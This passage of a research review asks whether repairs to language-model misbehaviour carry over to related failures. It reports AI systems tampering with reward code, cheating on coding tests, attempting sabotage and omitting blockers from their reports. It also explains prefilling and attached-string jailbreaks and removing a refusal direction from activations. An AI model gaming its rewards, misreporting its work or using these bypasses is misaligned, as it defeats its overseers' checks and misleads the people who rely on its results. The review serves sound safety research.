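Earlier work at Anthropic looked at whether removing a mild fault also removes a serious one. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour. The first task rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the final test, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward. Some models edited that code to increase their reward, which is known as reward tampering, although no earlier task had trained them to do it.

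The researchers then retrained a model to stop misbehaving on the early tasks, including the sycophantic ones. Reward tampering became less common but didn't disappear, so the repair partly transferred to a quite different failure. Ordinary harmlessness training, which the researchers had mixed in throughout, didn't prevent tampering. The experiment used an artificial series of tasks that taught the model to game its rewards, and tampering was rare even at its worst, so the experiment is better evidence that these failures can be connected than of how strongly they are connected in commercial models.

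*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, came closer to ordinary practice. It was about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a coding test pass without writing a working program. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding tests, including attempting sabotage.

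After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked, which supports the view that training coverage matters.

The same study bears on the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues had the least evidence against, because it shows that training on coding tasks can cause agent misbehaviour, at least if the model learns to cheat on them. This doesn't mean that it happened in Claude 4. A gap in safety coverage and a harmful side effect of other training could both be present, since the gap could allow the side effect to survive. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

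### Uneven improvement in OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's 2026 models have also improved more on some agent tests than on others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one honeypot, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% to zero, but in simulated coding work, the more serious problems, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, fell by only about half.

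Training aimed too closely at honeypots would produce this pattern, but a general improvement would too if the honeypot tested an easier kind of restraint than everyday coding does. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations without details of what OpenAI trained the model on.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

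An employer would probably regard staying within permissions and reporting failures as parts of being trustworthy at work. An agent that stays within its permissions but doesn't report that it never found a file can still cause harm, because someone may rely on its result. A test that checks only for forbidden actions would miss this omission.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz considers this a bad sign, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve, so behaviour may have worsened even where scores did not change.

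OpenAI has not shown a causal link between the fall in improper actions and the rise in omissions. Several things may have changed at once, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the scores alone can't show whether the same training caused both.

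## What a fix changes inside the model

Test scores can show that a fix failed to transfer, but they seldom show why, so researchers look inside models to see what the training changed. If a fix removed the mechanism behind a failure, other failures that depend on the same mechanism should improve too. If it only blocked one way of activating the mechanism, a prompt that activates it another way can still cause the failure. And if two failures depend on different mechanisms, fixing one may do nothing for the other, even if they look alike.

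### Directions in a model's activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of activations. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, uses 1,024 numbers per token. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. To find one for refusal, researchers subtract one average from another, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy:

r = average activations on refused prompts − average activations on answered prompts

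They can then change the activations h while the model runs. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

adding the direction: h + α r̂

removing the direction: h − (r̂ · h) r̂

r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, α sets how strongly the direction is added, and r̂ · h is the amount of the direction that h already contains. In an invented model with only two activations, if h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), adding the direction with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4), and removing it gives (0, 4).

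If adding a direction produces a behaviour and removing it stops the behaviour, the direction helps cause that behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, gives weaker evidence because it can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared, at each position, how a chat model and its base model would continue. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

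D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v) × log[p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v at position k, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the earlier tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model continued it more like the base model would.

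The first tokens of a response strongly affect whether a model refuses. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests. Making the base models open with a similar apology reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models have seen many refusals in pretraining and can continue one. Safety training can therefore produce good test scores by teaching little more than the opening.

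Ordinary training does little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening that would earn a penalty. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues add that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything that follows. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 within twenty tokens.

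If this account is right, training a model to recover from a bad opening should weaken both prefilling attacks and attached strings. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. Attached strings usually work in a similar way, because the search that produces them looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing.

Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When Bach and colleagues tested this method on the Llama 2 chat model, the success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.8% for prefilling and from 51.0% to 1.6% for attached strings. The training did not use attached strings, so the second drop is transfer to another jailbreak family. However, the 51.0% starting figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 43 points. The account gives less reason to expect an improvement on past-tense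 questions, which don't force an opening on the model.

A model can still recognise harm after the first sentence of a response, even when the change in its behaviour is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally introduces an assistant's reply, inserted it at various points in a response, and examined the activations there. The later the marker came, the easier it was to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The model evidently had information about the harm but wasn't using it to stop.

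The change can also extend beyond the opening of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow, but its method trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The difference from the untrained model then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

### Working around an ability the model keeps

Fine-tuning may also leave an unwanted ability in place and change only the situations in which the model uses it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they had chosen. They took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. The model could get those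 examples right by counting the old letter and adding that amount, but it would fail on strings where the difference changed.

Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons, or briefly training the model further, was often enough to restore the original behaviour. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories, though these are very different from commercial chat models.

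In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 medium after preference training against toxic language. They identified parts of the network that make offensive words more likely when active. The training reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left those parts almost unchanged. Many tiny changes elsewhere shifted the activations so that the toxic parts became less active. When the researchers made seven of the toxic parts easier to activate again, the score rose back to 0.458.

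*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on four models including Llama 3.1 8B, found that reducing the activations of a few toxic neurons explains only part of the drop in toxicity. Copying those neurons' activations from the trained model into the model from before preference training reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop. Most of it came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half the neurons pushed the model away from toxicity and half towards it, with a net reduction. The weights had again barely changed, which supports the view that preference training leaves the ability to produce toxic text in place.

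A fix can carry over to new prompts even when the model keeps the ability to produce the unwanted behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained a model on continuations of Wikipedia sentences, then tested it on prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity. Its responses to those prompts became less toxic, although it had only learned to bypass the components that produce toxic text. Removing those components might not be desirable, because a model needs to represent offensive language to recognise it in someone else's text.

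### How far suppressed behaviours return

If the ability survives the fix, later training may bring the behaviour back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting two faults, suppressing them in several ways and then training the models further.

The narrow fault was following misleading cues. To plant it, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an expert had chosen it. The example responses showed the model noticing the cue and following it. The researchers then measured how often adding a cue made the model switch to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without one. The rate was 26.1% for the original model and 70.3% after training.

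To suppress the fault, they used 1,000 other questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 5.9%, reinforcement learning to 6.6%, and their own method, PEARL, to 2.0%. PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning in which some attempts begin partway through one of the faulty model's bad responses, so the model practises recovering from mistakes it would seldom reach on its own. The idea comes partly from the work on shallow alignment.

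After the models were retrained on 2,000 more examples of following hints, the rates rose to 35.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 36.3% for reinforcement learning and 21.8% for PEARL. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL after the same amount of retraining.

The broad fault was emergent misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which 29.5% of its responses to unrelated, open-ended prompts were misaligned. No particular cue triggered this behaviour, so they suppressed it with 500 general safety examples. They then trained the repaired models on insecure code again, along with a copy of the original model that had never had the fault. The table shows the share of misaligned responses. Both reinforcement learning methods started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

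| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fault never planted | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

Training on the insecure code did more harm to the original model (first row), which had no hidden fault to recover, than to the repaired model. So although misalignment nearly quadrupled in the repaired model, this doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning had merely hidden the fault, because the insecure code could have introduced the behaviour anew.

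A fault that returns after unrelated training is more informative, because the new data doesn't teach it. When He and colleagues trained the hint-following models on 6,000 reasoning examples, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model repaired by supervised fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the model repaired by PEARL. Both rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%, so the models may have lost part of the repair and drifted towards ordinary behaviour rather than recovering the planted fault. The broad fault did not return after reasoning training, and in the model repaired by supervised fine-tuning it fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

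Durability and transfer are different properties. A model could permanently stop following the kinds of hint in its repair data and still follow a new kind. It could also improve on every neighbouring failure, then lose all of that improvement in the next round of training. The hint experiment used the same four kinds of cue in its repair data and test questions, so it provides little evidence about transfer.

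After PEARL had almost eliminated the broad misalignment, the researchers also gave the model the hint test. It followed misleading hints 25.6% of the time, compared with 32.6% for the original model, an apparent improvement of about a fifth. But in the earlier experiment, the original model's rate on the same test was 26.1%. The original model's two rates differ by nearly as much as the apparent improvement, so the fix may not have transferred at all.

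### Biases that use separate parts

Failures that people put in one category can depend on different parts of a model, as with the two kinds of sycophancy that Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer separately. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found something similar for social bias. They asked Gemma 2 9B to assign a gender, a race or a level of education to each of 41 occupations. They scored gender and race bias by the divergence between the model's answers and an even split. For education, where an even split would make no sense, they used the divergence from US employment statistics.

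To find the parts responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. They set 100 features per layer to zero while the model ran, selecting them by one of two methods. Attribution selected the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, and correlation selected features that tended to be active when a particular label was present.

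Removing the attribution features for the education task raised education bias, the intended target, by 75.5%, but cut gender bias by 9.7% and race bias by 9.4%. Removing the correlation features cut education bias by 30.7% and gender bias by about 4%, but raised race bias by 3%.

The individual answers suggest that the attribution edit made the model lose information about what each job requires and fall back on a common answer. Before the edit, the model gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's degree 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always chose a bachelor's degree. For counsellors, its answers shifted from mostly master's degrees to mostly bachelor's degrees. Losing this information is a failure of the edit, but it is different from a stronger prejudice about education.

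Recognising a group and stereotyping it also seem to be partly separate. When Shan and Mueller removed features they had found by asking the model to infer race from names, the model's racial bias about occupations fell by 34.2%, but its accuracy at inferring race fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%.

However, the results depended heavily on the form of the task. In the experiments above, the model wrote the label after the occupation or name. When it had to write the label first, every edit aimed at race increased racial bias. The gender edit was more robust, raising accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on pronoun questions that contradict occupational stereotypes, even though the researchers had chosen the features with the word lists. These were all temporary edits, mainly to one model, and fine-tuning the same model might change quite different parts.

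### Parts that many failures share

The best-known evidence for shared mechanisms comes from refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing one direction from the activations of chat models largely stopped them from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. If refusals on many topics depend on the same direction, it makes sense that training on some topics improves refusal on others, as in the past-tense repair. A shared direction also helps explain why refusal training so easily causes over-refusal.

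Later work found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacked an ability. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of features, and each also has features of its own that affect how the model phrases its refusal.

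Recognising harm and deciding to refuse also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

This may explain why refusal training remains narrow even though refusal can depend on a shared part of the model. The shared part helps only if the model recognises the request as harmful and nothing overrides the refusal. Either of the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues described can keep the shared part from helping.

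Research on bias has also found shared parts. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help a model recognise bias, using yes-or-no questions such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They then strengthened those neurons while the model ran, without any training. The table shows StereoSet's combined score for Llama 3.2 3B, where 1 is ideal.

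| Neurons strengthened | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.620 |
| Found with gender questions | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| Found with race questions | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Found with religion questions | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.684 |

Strengthening the neurons found with race questions closed 52% of the headroom for gender, 30% for race and 15% for religion. It improved the gender score slightly more than strengthening the neurons found with gender questions did. Strengthening the same number of random neurons worked much less well, so the choice of neurons mattered. The religion result is less certain because StereoSet has few religion questions.

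The difference in interventions may explain why these results look like the opposite of Shan and Mueller's. Pan and colleagues strengthened knowledge about what bias is, which could apply to any group, while Shan and Mueller removed features involved in particular answers about occupations. Pan and colleagues say that neurons behind biased behaviour tend to be specific to one group, and give this as a reason for strengthening the knowledge instead. A model could well have both a general ability to recognise stereotypes and a separate store of associations for each group.

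### Whether shared parts predict transfer

One would expect a fix to transfer only between failures that depend on the same parts of the model. A proper test would measure the overlap between several failures, predict which of them a fix for one would improve, and then train the fix and check the prediction. Each of the studies above covers some of these steps, but none covers all of them.

The work on shallow alignment comes closest to a convincing test. It identified a weakness that prefilling attacks and attached strings both exploit, and training the model to recover from bad openings made both less effective. But this was one prediction about two attacks already known to rely on the opening. To be convincing, the test would also need to include failures that should stay the same if the account is correct. Pan and colleagues tested neurons found with one group on other groups, but they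 didn't fine-tune the model.

It is also unclear which measure of overlap to use. Steering along any of the 11 refusal directions had nearly the same effect, although comparing the directions might have suggested 11 independent behaviours. Shan and Mueller's edits could help or harm depending on the order of a word and its label. Measures based on interventions are probably better than measures of similarity alone, but they too can change with the prompt, the layer and the method.

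Training also may not act on the parts of the model that researchers have identified. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the neurons most closely associated with toxicity accounted for only a small part of the improvement from preference training. Even if two failures share those neurons, a trained fix for one could work mostly by changing other parts of the model. To predict whether a fix will transfer, a developer would need to know which parts the failures share and which parts the training is likely to change.

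## How reward can favour a narrow repair over a general one

Rewarding a model for refusing, like training it on examples of refusals, can leave open how broadly a repair applies. A model rewarded for refusing harmful questions about the past could learn to refuse harmful requests in any form (a general repair) or only alarming questions about the past (a narrow one). Both repairs earn full reward on every harmful question about the past, however many the developer adds, so something other than the reward must determine which one the model learns.

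Researchers saw this problem in much smaller models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on one simple out-of-distribution case, recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. It gives examples from medical imaging, health records and language processing.

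### A model of competing policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out what reward does when several ways of behaving compete inside one model. They call each of these a policy, meaning a rule for responding to prompts. Their idealised model contains a fixed set of policies and picks one at random for each response:

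π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x), with w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π_i(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives that response. The weight w_i is the chance that the model uses policy i. (It is not one of the network's weights.) Each w_i depends on a number η_i, called a logit, and training can change only the logits.

If policy i earns an average reward of r_i on the training prompts, the whole model earns R̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i. Gradient ascent adjusts the logits in the direction that raises R̄ fastest, which works out as

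change in η_i = step size × w_i × (r_i − R̄)

A policy therefore becomes more likely if it earns more reward than the current average. Its probability also changes faster if the model already uses it often, because it then has more effect on the average.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when the policies in this process don't all earn the same reward, any policy that earns less than the best reward eventually vanishes. Under the same condition, they prove that if two policies tie for the best reward, the ratio of the initially larger weight to the smaller one keeps growing.

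In an invented example, the general repair starts with a weight of 0.1, the narrow repair with 0.3 and the old behaviour, with no repair, with 0.6. Both repairs earn a reward of 1. The old behaviour earns 0.2, because the model sometimes refused anyway. The average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and one step with a step size of 1 has these effects:

| Policy | Weight before | Change in logit | Weight after |
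|---|---|---|---|
| General repair | 0.100 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.048 | 0.111 |
| Narrow repair | 0.300 | 0.3 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.144 | 0.366 |
| No repair | 0.600 | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.52) = −0.192 | 0.523 |

Both repairs become more likely, but the narrow one goes from 3 times as likely as the general one to 3.3 times. If training continues in small steps until the old behaviour's weight falls to 0.10, the narrow repair's weight reaches about 0.80 and the general repair's returns to its starting value of about 0.10.

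The score on the target failure then rises from 0.52 to 0.92, which closes 83% of the gap to a perfect score. On a neighbouring failure, where only the general repair earns 1 and the other two policies earn 0.2, the score is 0.28 both before and after. The improvement has not transferred, even though a general repair was available to the model from the beginning.

### Identical questions under two labels

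To try this in a real language model, the researchers planted two policies, Alice and Bob, in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question. Both policies gave their names, but Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. After supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's responses, the model used each policy about half the time.

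The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model began to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model responded mostly as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0. Training under one label therefore made results under the other worse, which goes further than misbehaviour surviving a repair and reappearing in response to a cue.

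The same thing happened in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights. It also happened without labels, when the researchers used two different sets of questions. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17.2% to 34.3% but lowered accuracy on the other set from 36.5% to zero. In another version, the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, and accuracy on the untrained label fell from 55% to 11%.

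These results agree well with the first part of the proof, in which policies that earn less disappear. They don't show that reward favours a narrow repair over a general one, because none of the planted policies answered under both labels. Once Alice and Bob had replaced Gemma's ordinary behaviour, there was no broader policy left to select. An extension to six groups of tasks has the same limitation. Each of its 20 policies answered three groups and refused the rest, and training on three groups selected the policy that answered exactly those.

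An extension with dated tasks comes closer to a real contest between a narrow policy and a general one. Each question carried a year from 2024 to 2027. Three policies answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, refused later ones, and made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers then trained the model on 2025 questions, for which the 2025 policy and the more general 2026 policy earn the same reward. After this training, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time and the 2026 policy at most 19%. The 2026 policy therefore had a third as many fine-tuning examples as the 2025 policy and was used less than a quarter as often. This is what the second part of the proof predicts, although fine-tuning may not have reproduced the intended shares exactly.

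A second round of training, on 2026 questions, broke the tie and raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, since no planted policy answered them. A more direct test would add to the Alice and Bob experiment a policy that answers under both labels, and vary how common that policy is at the start.

### When the likelier policy extends its lead

The tie between the two repairs doesn't depend on the training method, but the growing lead does. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that under natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the model's probabilities change, tied policies keep their starting ratio. A common penalty has a similar effect. Developers often subtract from the reward a charge for moving away from the starting model, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026)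 derives the ideal result of such training:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. If two responses have the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If this also held for whole policies, the general repair in the invented example would have a weight of 0.25 once the old behaviour had gone, which is better than 0.10, but the narrow repair would still be three times as likely.

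Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to favour responses that are already likely. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, using a program that gave every correct proof the same reward. Training tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that the model already found likely, and almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. The researchers suspect that the optimiser (the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the network) causes this, rather than the objective. When they reduced the reward for the likelier correct proofs, the pattern reversed. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same dynamics as Barzdukas and colleagues and argue that one outcome must eventually take over, a question Barzdukas and colleagues leave open.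 Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability.

Neither remedy would favour a general repair over a narrow one. Both give rare responses relatively more reward, but the two repairs produce the same responses on the training prompts.

The assumption that training leaves the policies themselves unchanged is clearly false for real models. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format, and then rewarded them for correct answers to maths questions. The models consistently converged on one format and mostly dropped the others, although nobody had fine-tuned them to have competing policies. But training also refined the solutions within the format that took over.

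The starting shares were a poor guide to which format would win. In one model, a format that began at 28% beat a rival that began at 62%. When the researchers doubled the rival's data in pretraining, the starting shares were similar but the rival won, even though its solutions were less accurate at the start. The idealised model can explain the first result if the winning format was more accurate, but not the second, because the less accurate format should have vanished.

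### What sets the starting weights

The narrow repair comes to dominate in the invented example because it starts with more weight. If a real model started with more weight on the general repair, the same process would favour transfer. Something like this may have happened in Song and colleagues' experiment when abstention carried over from mathematics to factual questions, since abstaining only on mathematics would have earned the same reward.

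The starting weights presumably come largely from pretraining, which also supplies the behaviour a model falls back on in situations its safety training didn't cover. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show how much the starting model can matter. They took small base models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order, and tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated the prompts' success rates on one model with those on the other.

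| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |

The same safety examples therefore left somewhat different gaps depending on chance details of pretraining. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety examples differed, and in 27% when the pretraining run differed. Still, a correlation of 0.811 means that the models shared most of their weak points. The safety training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference training on fixed examples, so the study is evidence that training data does not fully determine a repair, but it does not test the mixture model itself.

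Behavioural tests may not reveal differences in starting weights that affect how a model responds to later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final data. The branches refused harmful requests at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but after identical preference training, the branch that had finished on safety data refused them significantly more often than four of the other five.

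Simplicity is another possible influence, but it could favour either repair. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, discuss what might favour one motivation over another when both earn equal reward. A general motivation may need fewer of the network's parameters than a collection of special cases. Training also reinforces it in many situations, but reinforces a narrow habit only where that habit applies. But narrow habits can be quicker to compute, and a handful of them may be enough if the training tasks vary little. What counts as simple also depends on what the model already represents. If it has a representation of harm that works across tenses and languages, refusing harmful requests in general could be a small change. If the tense of a question is easier to detect, a narrow rule based on tense could be the smaller change.

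In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) could measure such preferences directly because they used very small agents in simple mazes. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could learn to look for crosses or for red things. In tests with new pairs of objects, the agents mostly generalised by shape rather than colour. If a second training stage had a goal that shared a feature with the first, the agents relied more on the shared feature and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could change what they preferred at the end. By analogy, a model that has already learned to refuse certain alarming words might learn little else from a second fix whose prompts contain the same words. However, the agents were small image-processing networks, so the results don't show which features a language model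 would favour.

Reinforcement learning may also be biased towards leaving other behaviour unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on new tasks and found that reinforcement learning barely affected its scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. They explain this by showing that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the starting model's behaviour. This tendency protects useful skills, but it might also preserve neighbouring failures, since those are existing behaviour too. This is only a conjecture, because they tested abilities, not failures. They also measured closeness on prompts from the new task, where a narrow and a general repair can produce the same behaviour.

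A capable model could in principle resist generalisation on purpose, but none of the results above depends on that.

Reward can favour the general repair once the training prompts include some on which the two repairs differ. Suppose half the prompts in the invented example now come from a form that the narrow repair doesn't cover. The narrow repair's average reward drops to 0.6, the general repair still earns 1, and the model's average is 0.40. On the first step both logits rise by 0.06, because the general repair's higher reward only just makes up for its lower weight. After that the general repair gains faster, and with enough training it dominates. However, a policy that combined two narrow repairs, one for each form, would also earn full reward, so reward wouldn't favour the general repair over that policy.

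## Why narrow harmful training spreads and whether repairs spread too

Narrow harmful training can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere, although narrow repairs often don't spread. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, and it raises the question of why a few thousand good examples don't affect behaviour as broadly as a few thousand bad ones.

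### The original result and its replications

The training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws and the assistant didn't mention them. Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets, one of which paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough. They proposed that an assistant looks malicious when it quietly slips flaws into someone's program, but not when it supplies them on request.

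The study's best-known figure, a 20% misalignment rate, comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, so they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference in misalignment.

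GPT-4o became misaligned again, with a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a deception test and 13.4 on a new set of 240 unfinished sentences. Only two open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed a significant effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI without using code, by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. They also saw the effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, and when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The effect is real, but its size is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially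 when researchers re-scored identical answers with another judge or threshold.

### A shift in general character

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. A malicious character would write insecure code, so strengthening that character reduces error on the training examples. That character would also do many other bad things, so the model starts doing them too.

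Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models, where strengthening a single feature could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a similar set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the persona existed before that training than finding it in a model that is already misaligned.

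*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* tested the idea through behaviour. The researchers trained two smaller models on answers to questions about health, careers and cars, using either answers written in the voice of an evil character or answers that were merely incorrect. The evil answers produced strong misalignment and the incorrect ones almost none. Only the incorrect ones lowered scores on general knowledge, so lost knowledge can't be what makes a model malicious. However, the evil answers openly displayed the malice that the tests measured, so its spread from health to careers is less surprising than malice that results from training on code.

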